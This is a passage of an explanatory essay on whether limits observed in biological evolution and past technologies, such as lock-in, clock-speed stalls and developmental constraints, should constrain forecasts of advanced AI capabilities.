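# Should limits on technological trajectories constrain forecasts of advanced AI?

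## What limits on evolution and on technology are

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly extend trends in computing power, spending and test scores. No trend in technology continues forever, and forecasters disagree about whether the limits on AI are near enough, or firm enough, to change a forecast. People often approach this question by comparing technology with biological evolution. In more than three billion years of evolution, no animal has come to roll on wheels or fly with a jet engine, though engineers have built both. If evolution did not produce such useful designs in all that time, human engineering may have similar gaps, and people may never manage to build some kinds of AI that look possible in theory.

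Animals lack wheels partly because evolution could not produce them and partly because wheels would not have been useful enough, and not all of the causes apply to engineering. Physics allows living things to have rotating parts, since many bacteria swim by spinning a corkscrew-shaped tail, the flagellum, on a molecular motor. But a large animal's wheel would have to turn freely, so no blood vessel could cross into it, and living tissue inside it would starve. A wheel of dead material, like horn, might avoid this problem. A partly formed wheel would also be useless to an animal, so it is hard to see how a whole one could evolve gradually. Even a complete wheel is less useful without roads. Rolling resistance is five to eight times as high on ordinary soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. When the Roman Empire's roads fell into disrepair, people across the Middle East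 and North Africa gave up wheeled transport for camels.

### What holds evolution back

In biology, a "constraint" is anything that keeps natural selection from fully fitting a trait to its function. Fitch (2012) points out in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* that evolutionary theory predicts only the best of the nearby options, not the best design overall. Biologists' terms for the different kinds of constraint are notoriously inconsistent, but four headings cover most of them: physics and materials, development, history, and search.

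Physics and materials explain why no animal has a jet engine. Squid propel themselves by squirting water, but a jet engine burns fuel at well over a thousand degrees, which no tissue survives. *A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012) describes a subtler limit, on very long nerve cells. In vertebrates, some of the cells that sense touch run unbroken from the skin to the base of the brain. In the largest blue whales such a cell is probably 30 metres long or more, and in the longest sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs, it may have reached 40 to 50 metres. Even at 100 metres a second, a signal from the tip of a sauropod's tail would have taken several tenths of a second to arrive. Wedel describes these animals as close to the real physical and chemical limits on living systems. A copper wire of the same length carries a signal in well under a millionth of a second, so this limit comes from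 nerve tissue and would not constrain a designer who could choose another material.

As an embryo develops, some variants arise readily and others hardly ever. The standard definition of a developmental constraint, from a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, refers to "biases on the production of variant phenotypes", a phenotype being the body and behaviour an organism ends up with. A favourite example is that every adult centipede has an odd number of leg pairs, even in a group where the number ranges from 27 to 191, so no centipede has exactly a hundred legs. The simple explanation is that the embryo lays down its segments two at a time. Brena and Akam (2013), in *An analysis of segmentation dynamics throughout embryogenesis in the centipede Strigamia maritima*, followed the genes involved and found that most segments do begin as doubles, but that the last ten or so form singly.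 The explanation now holds only if the number of single segments never varies, which they think reasonable but have not shown. The pattern in the legs is still as regular as before, but its mechanism is less certain than it looked.

Development can also set a limit by making a variant harmful, as it does with mammal necks. Nearly all mammals have seven neck bones, including the giraffe and the almost neckless narwhal. Fitch remarks that an engineer who wanted a longer neck would repeat the module, and other vertebrates did evolve that way. *Why sauropods had long necks; and why giraffes have short necks* gives up to 19 neck bones for sauropods, 25 for swans and 76 for one extinct marine reptile. Mammal embryos often have a different number too, but they rarely survive to reproduce. In *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals*, Varela-Lasheras, Bakker and colleagues (2011)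 cite evidence that about 7.5 percent of human conceptions have an unusual number of neck bones, and that virtually all of these individuals die before they could reproduce. The early stage that fixes the number of neck bones also lays out much of the rest of the body, so a change there brings serious defects elsewhere. Sloths and manatees are the exceptions to the rule of seven. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues suggest that these slow-living animals suffer less from the side effects, and compare them to dog breeds that keep extra toes because people look after the dogs. If they are right, mammals keep seven neck bones because changing the number usually does serious harm, and a lineage that suffers less harm can evolve a different number.

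The definition itself also poses a difficulty, which *The logic of monsters* raises. Calling something a bias requires some idea of what would have happened without it, and it is unclear what unbiased development would look like. Anyone who argues that technology is "held back" likewise needs to explain how it would have developed otherwise.

History limits evolution because every lineage starts from the body it inherits. The nerve that works most of the voice box leaves the brain, runs down the neck into the chest, loops round the great vessels near the heart and climbs back up. The loop is short in the embryo, before the neck has formed, but the nerve has to stretch as the neck grows. In the tallest giraffes it covers almost 5 metres, and by Wedel's estimate it covered at least 28 metres in the dinosaur *Supersaurus*. All living four-limbed vertebrates have this detour, and no known species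 has lost it. Wedel calls this a developmental constraint, and it is also a historical one, because the way an embryo develops is inherited. The giraffe functions despite this poor design. Its nerve has thicker and better insulated fibres, which carry signals faster and make up for some of the distance.

The remaining limit comes from how evolution searches. Natural selection works through small changes, without foresight, and every intermediate form must survive and breed. Biologists usually picture this with the geneticist Sewall Wright's fitness landscape, a map on which each location represents a genetic makeup and its height represents how well the organism does. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reviews this work and explains that a population climbing a smooth landscape reaches the top, but on a rugged one it may stop on a minor peak surrounded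 by valleys. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that the wheel lies on the far side of such a valley.

Laboratory work on molecules gives some measure of how much valleys restrict evolution. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examines 29 cases in which changing four of a protein's building blocks makes it better at its job. The four changes can happen in 24 different orders, and the number of orders in which every step was an improvement ranged from one to 12. These counts include only direct routes. Longer routes, through changes that are not part of the final design, make adaptation easier. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 15,673 variants of a stretch of DNA to which a bacterial protein binds. Large populations cannot cross the valleys in this landscape, because selection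 weeds out even slightly harmful mutations. Some high peaks can be reached from only one variant, and others from 8,231, a little over half of the total. How far a blind search gets therefore depends not only on how rugged the landscape is, but also on where the search starts and how many routes lead around the valleys.

### Paradigms and trajectories

Technologies inherit designs, although they don't develop from embryos. The economist Giovanni Dosi introduced the terms people still use for this in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He argued that technical and economic factors shape each other, and rejected two simpler accounts, one in which market demand brings about new technology and one in which science produces it regardless of economic conditions. This interaction produces a technological paradigm, a term he modelled on the scientific paradigms of the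 historian Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm consists of a model of the thing to build and the problems that model makes worth solving. In the microprocessor paradigm, for example, anyone who accepts the basic design knows to work on fitting in more components, making them smaller and getting more computation out of them.

A technological trajectory is the path of improvement inside a paradigm. Engineers on a trajectory get better at solving a particular set of problems, and firms build their skills and factories around it, sometimes to the point of lock-in. This is the closest thing in technology to a body plan, but the comparison is imperfect because a trajectory can end while the technology, in the wider sense, continues. For example, vacuum tubes stopped improving as the basis of computers, and transistors replaced them. A forecaster who extends one curve therefore assumes both that the trajectory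 has room left and that no new paradigm will replace it. The current paradigm in AI is the large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training process adjusts step by step on specialised chips.

### Four meanings of "limit"

"AI will hit a limit" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A limit can mean a physical ceiling, a bound that holds regardless of who designs a system or what they build it with. The best-known example in computing is Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature that is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt can power at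 most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. The distance between present performance and a limit is called headroom, which forecasters usually state in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A device that used a thousand times Landauer's minimum energy for each erasure would have three OOMs of headroom.

A reachable ceiling is the best result a particular search can get to from its starting point, and it may be far below the physical ceiling. For example, an ordinary transistor at room temperature needs a change of at least about 60 millivolts at its control terminal to cut the current through it tenfold. This minimum follows from the way electrons climb over an energy barrier inside the device, so refining the device does not lower it. A switch in which electrons tunnel through the barrier isn't bound by this minimum, and researchers have made such switches in the laboratory.

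Other limits restrict how fast a technology can improve. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, so the world's output of AI chips cannot rise tenfold in a month, even if the chips themselves could still get much better. Such a limit need not lower the level a technology finally reaches, but it can still determine what happens by a given date.

Cost can limit a technology even when nothing else does. Computing work in AI is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose that training some future system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that a dollar buys 10¹⁸. Training it would cost a trillion dollars, which quite possibly nobody would pay, even though no law of physics prevents it.

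Costs fall, however, and they fall with some regularity. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making aircraft dropped by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, puts this as

C = a × X⁻ᵇ

where C is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Take a first unit at $100 and b = 0.322. Each doubling then multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −0.322, which is 0.80, a fall of 20 percent. The second unit costs $80, the fourth $64, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $11. To get from there to just over $1 takes another ten doublings, which means a million units in all.

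Two features of the formula matter for forecasts. First, it sets no minimum cost. If the raw materials in each unit cost $5, the law must fail somewhere above that, but the formula can't be used to predict where. Second, cost depends on production, not time. A technology whose output doubles every year gets cheaper quickly, while one whose output has levelled off hardly gets cheaper, even if it has the same b and its cost is still far above the minimum.

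### How a limit enters a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) surveys how people forecast advanced AI. The research organisation RAND published the review, which was drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers. Some forecasters poll experts, and others read prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Others build compute-centric models, which project computing power and investment forward to estimate when there will be enough for a given level of ability. Limits are most explicit in compute-centric models, because the forecaster has to write down a growth rate and decide how long it lasts.

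Many such models use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If developers use ten times as many FLOP as before, and better algorithms make each FLOP five times as productive, effective compute grows fiftyfold, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The two factors can have different limits, so chips could stop improving while algorithms continue to improve, or the reverse.

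Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and some AI capability needs five orders of magnitude more than today. A simple forecast is that the capability arrives in five years. A limit can change this forecast in three ways.

A limit can cap the outcome. If effective compute can never grow by more than four orders of magnitude, the capability does not arrive, at least by this route. A cap at eight orders of magnitude leaves the forecast unchanged, because it would have no effect before the eighth year.

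A limit can slow growth. If growth falls to half an order of magnitude a year after the first three years because factories or budgets cannot keep up, the remaining two orders of magnitude take four years, and the capability arrives in year seven.

A limit can also lower the probability that the outcome occurs at all. Suppose the forecaster was 90 percent confident, then comes to think there is a 30 percent chance of a ceiling below five OOMs. If the original doubts had nothing to do with ceilings, the probability drops to 63 percent. This is the natural way to treat a limit that may not exist, and much of the discussion of reachable ceilings is about limits of that kind.

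Much also depends on which event is being forecast. In the 2023 expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years, but the gap here is 69 years. Many respondents seem to have believed in limits that have little to do with the machines themselves.

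Four positions recur in this debate. Some people hold that technology is limited much as evolution is, because designers also start from what they inherit and get stuck at local optima, so forecasts should be lowered. Others reply that engineers can plan ahead, start afresh and borrow from anywhere, so what evolution failed to produce is a poor guide to what AI can become. A third group uses nature's designs as a benchmark. They argue that the human brain shows its level of intelligence is physically possible on about twenty watts, and that an estimate of the brain's computation can serve as a biological anchor, a guide to how much computing AI will need. A fourth group looks for limits outside the machine, in tasks where greater intelligence can help only a little, experiments that can't be sped up, and institutions that are slow to change.

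## The view that technology is bounded much as evolution is

Inventors, like natural selection, start from what already exists and change it, though they go about it differently. People who expect technology to stall as evolution has stalled base their argument on this similarity.

*Spaces of the possible* (2014), by the biologist Andreas Wagner and the writer William Rosen, lists nine features common to innovation in biology and technology. In both, innovation proceeds by trial and error. Innovations spread sideways as well as from parent to offspring, as when bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria or firms copy ideas from other industries. Similar innovations also arise more than once. The camera-like eye evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In both biology and technology,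 long quiet periods alternate with bursts of change.

The "wall" in the paper's subtitle is the habit of treating technological and biological innovation as different in kind, not a limit on what technology can do. Wagner and Rosen want to end that habit. To explain the features the two kinds of innovation share, they propose thinking of all possible designs as a space in which neighbouring designs differ by one small change. Many different designs in such a space can do the same job, so separate searches unsurprisingly arrive at similar solutions.

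The same idea gives some grounds for optimism. In 2011 Karthik Raman and Wagner explored a space of about 10⁴⁵ electronic logic circuits. Circuits that computed the same function formed large connected networks, and a few changes could usually turn a circuit with one function into a circuit with another. So a search that resembles evolution need not get stuck. Whether it does depends on how the designs are connected, as with the stretches of DNA in the previous section.

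A stronger argument for limits is that inventors mostly work with existing technologies. *Invention as a combinatorial process*, a study of US patents, finds that combining these technologies has been the main driver of modern invention, and that entirely new functions contribute very little once a field is mature. Evolution also reuses old parts. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* gives the example of feathers, which first kept dinosaurs warm and later became essential to bird flight.

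If inventions are combinations, nobody can make one before its components exist. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested this idea in a computer model that wired simple logic gates together at random and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs. The model eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are about 10¹⁷⁷'⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so random wiring alone would never have found the right one. The model succeeded because it first built circuits for simpler needs and then used them as parts. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complex circuits did not appear. Some AI capabilities may likewise require a component that nobody currently has a reason to build.

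But progress can be quick once the components exist. Ruiz-Trillo, Casacuberta and colleagues (2026), in *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals*, point out that cameras, music players, games and internet access matured in separate industries before an operating system combined them in one device. They suspect that animals originated in a similar way. Most of the genes animals need already existed in their single-celled relatives, and by one estimate only 25 are unique to animals. Someone who tracked only telephones, or only the number of new genes, would not have expected such large changes so soon.

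One of these biologists, Ricard Solé, compared biological and technological evolution with other colleagues in 2013. They found that technology shares evolution's tinkering and its contingency, meaning that accidents of history affect which designs survive. They also found convergence, in which separate histories lead to the same result. A forecaster can expect someone to find a good design eventually if convergence is strong, but strong contingency means it may never appear. Solé and his colleagues also describe planned design in technology that has no equivalent in nature, a difference on which the opposing view relies.

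In comparing technology with evolution, Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues follow the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided an analogy into known similarities, known differences, and points where nobody yet knows whether the comparison holds. These unsettled points can suggest hypotheses, which still need testing. Technology is known to resemble evolution in combining old parts, but whether it therefore has the same limits is unsettled. Philosophers of science have given little help with this question because, according to Reydon's *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking* (2025), they had not systematically examined how evolutionary theory is applied in other fields.

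### How an accident can become permanent

Contingency matters more when people can't easily correct a bad start. Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because users can share skills, spare parts and files. Arthur showed in 1989 that this effect, which economists call increasing returns, can make a bad start hard to correct.

Suppose that two new technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. At first all customers choose their favourite, so the lead wanders as in a series of coin tosses. But once A is 21 adopters ahead, its advantage of 2.1 exceeds the 2 points by which some customers prefer B, so every customer from then on chooses A. On average, one technology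 or the other gets this far ahead after 441 adoptions (21 squared), and which one does depends only on the order in which customers happen to arrive.

The winner can also be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose now that all customers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 5 and gains 2. The first customer chooses A, and so does every later customer. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 25. This is a local optimum much like those in Wright's fitness landscape, since no single customer gains by switching.

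In both examples, customers consider only each option's current value, and nobody owns B. An owner who saw B's potential could pay roughly the first 25 customers to take it. B would then be worth more than A's starting value, and customers would choose it without being paid. Whether lock-in does lasting harm therefore depends on whether anyone can recognize the better option and profit from it.

Economists have argued over this mostly with one example, the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David described how the layout took shape in the early 1870s, partly to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought the machines their typists knew, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout with the most common letters on the middle row, but hardly anyone switched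 to it. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy experiments were badly designed, and Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, was the Navy's expert on such studies at the time. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists needed about 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. With further practice, typists on QWERTY then improved more than those who had switched. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited later research that estimated the advantage of Dvorak's layout at a few percent at most.

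Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument. QWERTY shows that an accidental design can last 150 years, but even a 5 percent loss of speed is only 0.02 orders of magnitude. It may have lasted because so little was at stake. If another keyboard had let people type ten times as fast, employers would have had a strong reason to pay for retraining. Lock-in is a more serious limit where switching is expensive, or where nobody can tell how much better an alternative would be.

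Both conditions can apply in AI. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers knew the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but for decades ordinary processors ran it too slowly. Around 2012 the method succeeded on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Hooker reports that a network learned to recognise cats on 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

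The success of neural networks may now be holding back other ideas. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design that some researchers hoped would recognise objects more reliably. Its operations ran poorly on the chips in common use at the time. By Hooker's figures, developing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. That is a lot for a research group with an untested idea, though little for the largest AI companies.

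The hardware lottery delayed neural networks by decades, which is long enough to make a forecast badly wrong, but it did not rule them out permanently. It is a reason to doubt forecasts about unconventional kinds of AI, but it gives little reason to lower forecasts for the kind that suits today's chips. If better designs exist that nobody has had the hardware to try, AI has more room to improve than its present path suggests.

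### Technologies that stopped improving

Some technologies have reached a ceiling, at least on the measure that people used to follow. One example is a processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second. Intel sold a processor that ran at 33 million steps a second in 1990 and one that ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, more than a hundred times as many. Twenty years later its fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 billion, only 1.6 times as many. Heat caused the slowdown. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and for decades manufacturers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. By the early 2000s they could not lower it much further, because the 60-millivolt minimum means that a transistor that switches at a very low voltage never turns fully off and wastes power even when idle.

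Airliners stopped getting faster much earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, about as fast as airliners do today. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde flew passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, so faster travel was physically possible. But it burned far more fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only 14 entered airline service.

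Long-distance communication is close to a physical limit on speed. Before the first lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, news took more than a week to cross by ship. A cable that opened in 2015 carries a signal from New York to London and back in about 59 milliseconds. Nothing can travel faster than light, which needs about 37 milliseconds for the same trip, so future inventions can cut the time by at most a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude.

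In each of these cases, a forecast of a ceiling on the familiar measure would have been right, but it is less clear what that ceiling implied for the technology as a whole. Processors provide the clearest test. When clock speeds stalled, designers began putting more processing units on each chip to work in parallel. Intel's 2004 processor could do at most about 15 billion FLOP a second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 67 trillion at the same numerical precision, more than 4,000 times as many, on roughly six times the power and at about half the clock speed. A forecaster who assumed in 2004 that computing would stall along with clock speed would have been wrong by about 3.6 orders of magnitude within 18 years.

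Adding processing units helped some programs more than others. It does little for programs in which each step needs the result of the one before, and these have gained far less since 2004. Neural networks benefited more because they mostly perform multiplications that can run in parallel.

Data transmission and air travel have also grown much more in volume than in speed. The first optical-fibre cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, carried a few hundred million bits a second, and a cable finished in 2017 could carry 160 trillion. This greatly increased the amount of data people could send but barely shortened the wait for an answer from London. Air travel grew to about 80 times its 1960 volume by 2019, but flying from New York to London still takes about seven hours. A stall on one measure therefore limits a forecast only if the outcome depends on that measure and nothing else can take its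 place. A forecaster of AI who expects transistors to stop shrinking should also consider whether more chips, better chip designs or better algorithms could supply the same computing.

### How forecasters use the argument

In 2022, the writer Magnus Vinding made one of the more careful attempts to apply such limits to AI. Vinding distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence": an individual's mental abilities, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Building a skyscraper takes the second kind, which depends on cranes, steelworks and power stations as well as clever people. Vinding then compares two models of progress. In Model 1, individual mental ability is the main bottleneck, and once machines surpass people in it, the economy could double in months or weeks. In Model 2, mental ability is one bottleneck among many, and growth continues roughly as in recent decades even if machines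 outdo people at every mental task. Vinding favours Model 2, and places the mathematician I. J. Good close to the first model and the AI researcher François Chollet close to the second.

One of Vinding's reasons is that human brains have not grown in the past 20,000 years, so better tools and accumulated culture must explain most of the progress since. Another is that computers have been far better than people at some mental tasks since about 1950, yet growth has slowed. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. The fastest supercomputer had also fallen an order of magnitude behind the trend of 1993 to 2013. Many basic machines, such as electric motors and pumps, already work at around 90 percent efficiency, which leaves less than 0.05 orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

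Vinding regards each of these observations as weak evidence and finds them fairly compelling only in combination. But they are not independent. Energy use and economic output rise and fall together, so a slowdown in both is closer to one piece of evidence than two. Some also have other explanations. World population growth fell from about 2 percent a year to 1.2 percent over the same period, which accounts for a good part of the economic slowdown. Motors are also not typical of all machines. When it is 10 degrees colder outside than in, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. While supercomputers fell behind their trend, the computing that went into the largest AI models grew four- to fivefold a year, because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer.

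Vinding's main distinction holds up better than the figures. In the three years after he wrote, AI improved rapidly while the world economy kept growing at about 3 percent a year. Model 2 predicts this, but the slow growth does not refute Model 1, which predicts an explosion only once machines surpass people in enough of the abilities that matter. Either way, Vinding's argument is about economic growth, so it gives little reason to lower a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do.

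*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that AI will probably level off near a very intelligent person who somehow remembers everything humans know. It compares AI's growth to that of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the edge of the dish, and names five limits: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of science, and the unpredictability of the world. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing. Algorithms tend to improve most at the start, as sorting methods did in the 1950s. Developers have already used much of the best text, and new knowledge requires experiments, which take time. Even a far more intelligent machine could not forecast the weather many days ahead, because small errors grow too quickly.

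The argument that growth must end is sound, and a single binding limit is enough to end it. But the bacteria example shows only that growth stops somewhere, and the essay needs a reason to think AI will stop near human ability. Readers who commented on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* disputed this step. They argued that better algorithms must be possible because people learn from far less data than AI models do. They also argued that human brains have limits that machines lack, since brains must fit through the birth canal and their cells fire at most about a hundred times a second. One reader agreed that progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to flatten far above human level. The author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's learning in advance, which would make people's need for less data weaker evidence that better algorithms are possible. He or she conceded,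 though, that the point about algorithms was the weakest of the five.

The claim about new knowledge is also too general. It is strongest for drugs or materials, where someone has to run a slow test. In mathematics, a machine can often check a result without any experiment. In an early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system went beyond what people already knew by finding a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had required since 1969.

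Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, treats a ceiling below human level as one of four possible futures and asks what would have to be true for it to occur. In this "upper-bound scenario", the machines that people design never learn to operate without human instructions, and nor do those machines' descendants. The paper, which first appeared in Japanese in 2018, names six constraints that could decide between the four futures:

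1. whether machines can act autonomously in a wide range of situations
2. whether they can improve their own structure
3. how much energy computation needs
4. how long it takes to test and build new physical equipment
5. how hard it is to stay ahead of rivals
6. how far apart a system's components are, since signals between them cannot outrun light

Only the first two determine whether the upper-bound scenario occurs. The others mostly affect how fast machines improve and whether one machine could come to dominate the rest. Takahashi finds no physical law against a machine that matches the brain's computation, and assumes that people will eventually build anything physics allows if they invest enough in it. It is unclear whether they can develop human-like versatility at a realistic cost, so cost may keep machines from reaching the upper bound even though physics does not.

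Evidence on the first constraint has accumulated since 2018. Takahashi suggests measuring autonomy partly by how long a machine can act without human direction. In 2025, the research organisation METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. The length has continued to grow. Software is only one kind of work, but this growth would be surprising if autonomy had a ceiling far below human level.

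The second constraint depends largely on whether designers can improve a system one part at a time. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with ten possible versions. If a designer can judge each part separately, there are 100 versions to test, but if the value of each part depends on all the others, there are ten billion combinations. The number of bones in a mammal's neck is hard to change because of this kind of dependence. Takahashi notes that nobody had shown whether the parts of a machine with human-level intelligence could be improved separately. If they could, people who were unable to design such a machine directly might still build a simpler one that improves itself to that level and beyond. The upper-bound scenario requires both direct design and self-improvement to fail.

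## The view that engineering escapes evolution's constraints

Engineers build on what already exists, as evolution does, but they can also throw a design away and start again. People who expect AI to go far beyond present systems often argue from differences like this one. They attribute the gaps in what evolution has produced to its search method and materials, and they think engineers share few of these limitations.

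In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg ask of each proposed improvement to the human body why people have not already evolved it. Their question helps to sort the differences between evolution and engineering. One possible answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, for example, which was harder to supply when food was scarce. Another is that people want something that does not help them reproduce. A third, which matters most here, is that evolution could never have produced the change, however useful it was. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with the best modern ones.

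### The constraints one by one

Evolution has trouble reaching a better design when the intermediate forms are useless or harmful, and the human appendix may be an example. Appendicitis often killed people before modern surgery, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without the organ. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection may be unable to eliminate it gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

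Engineers can also fund a long series of intermediate versions that are useless in themselves. The most advanced AI chips are made with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Researchers first formed images with such light in the mid-1980s, but chipmakers did not use it in mass production until about 2019. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, spent more than 6 billion euros developing them. Natural selection could not have kept improving a useless organ for decades, because it does not act on future benefits. But the machines still needed funders who believed they would eventually work, so engineers can also fail to reach a design if the useless stages last too long.

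Foresight also lets engineers change several parts at once. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates why this is hard for evolution. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, and one animal in ten carries each of them. Only one animal in 100,000 has all five, and most of its offspring lose the combination again. An engineer can make all five changes together, but has to know which five to make. If the value of each part depends on all the others, as in the ten-part system with ten billion combinations, engineers soon can't predict what will work and go back to trial and error.

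A species cannot borrow a good design from a distant relative. In a vertebrate's eye, the nerves run in front of the cells that detect light, creating a blind spot where they leave the eye. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerves run behind those cells. Digital cameras once had a similar flaw, because the wiring on their sensors lay in front of the light-detecting layer and blocked some of the light. But manufacturers learned to turn the sensor over, and by about 2009 they were selling ordinary cameras with such sensors.

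The difference is clearest with materials. Cells build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes, which is why Bostrom and Sandberg think no animal could evolve diamond teeth. The forces that fold a protein are also tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. These weak forces suit evolution because they often allow a small mutation to produce a slightly different protein that still works. Engineers don't need materials that tolerate mutation, so they can use steel or silicon.

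An animal must also grow from a single cell, stay alive at every stage, and reproduce. A jet engine doesn't have to do any of this, because factories build it and mechanics repair it. People can make a wider range of things because those things don't have to assemble themselves, but the need for factories still limits how fast people can make more of them.

Even so, engineers are much quicker than evolution. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years in humans, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. A manufacturer can put a better part into every new product within a year or two.

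### Whether AI training has evolution's handicaps

Developers choose a neural network's general layout, its data and a measure of error, but nobody designs the inside part by part. A procedure called gradient descent sets the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers. At each step it calculates how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

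Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, and it improves only what the error measure covers. But each step uses far more information. A developer who changed one parameter at a time to find how each of 100 billion parameters affects the error would have to run the network 100 billion times. Backpropagation, the standard method, finds all these slopes together with about as much computation as three runs. All the parameters then change at once, so gradient descent can make an improvement that needs five changes together, provided the slope leads towards it.

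Valleys also seem to matter less. A network is trapped only where the error rises in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to raise or lower the error, the chance that all of them would raise it would be one in four with two directions and about one in 10³⁰¹ with a thousand. Real networks are not that random, but with billions of directions, at least one usually lowers the error. Developers also have the same freedoms as other engineers in choosing the layout, the data and the chips.

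Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) describes a further handicap of evolution. Animals pass their genes to the next generation, but most of what they learn during their lives dies with them. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution updates the genes once in that time. Humans lose less of what they learn because they pass some of it on through culture. If they pass on one ten-thousandth of it, about 120,000 updates survive each generation, and Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This figure is very rough because nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with one in the genes, but even if it is a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster.

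AI developers do not discard learning on this scale. They put much of their computing into one long training run, in which every step builds on the last. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing than the one before that reusing the old work would save little.

Evolution reached human intelligence despite enormous waste, which supports the case for a high ceiling. That waste also weakens a popular argument for sudden progress, which predicts a "sharp left turn" when AI's abilities leap ahead, as human abilities did once culture took off. Pope replies that culture let humans use a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste, and that AI training has no similar waste to recover. He thinks AI could still improve very fast for other reasons, for example if AI systems take over AI research, but the human example is then no guide to how fast.

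### Minds as an existence proof

Evolution produced human intelligence despite its handicaps. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that engineers can therefore do the same, and before very long. The argument is that a problem that a blind search solved cannot be extremely hard. Moravec compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

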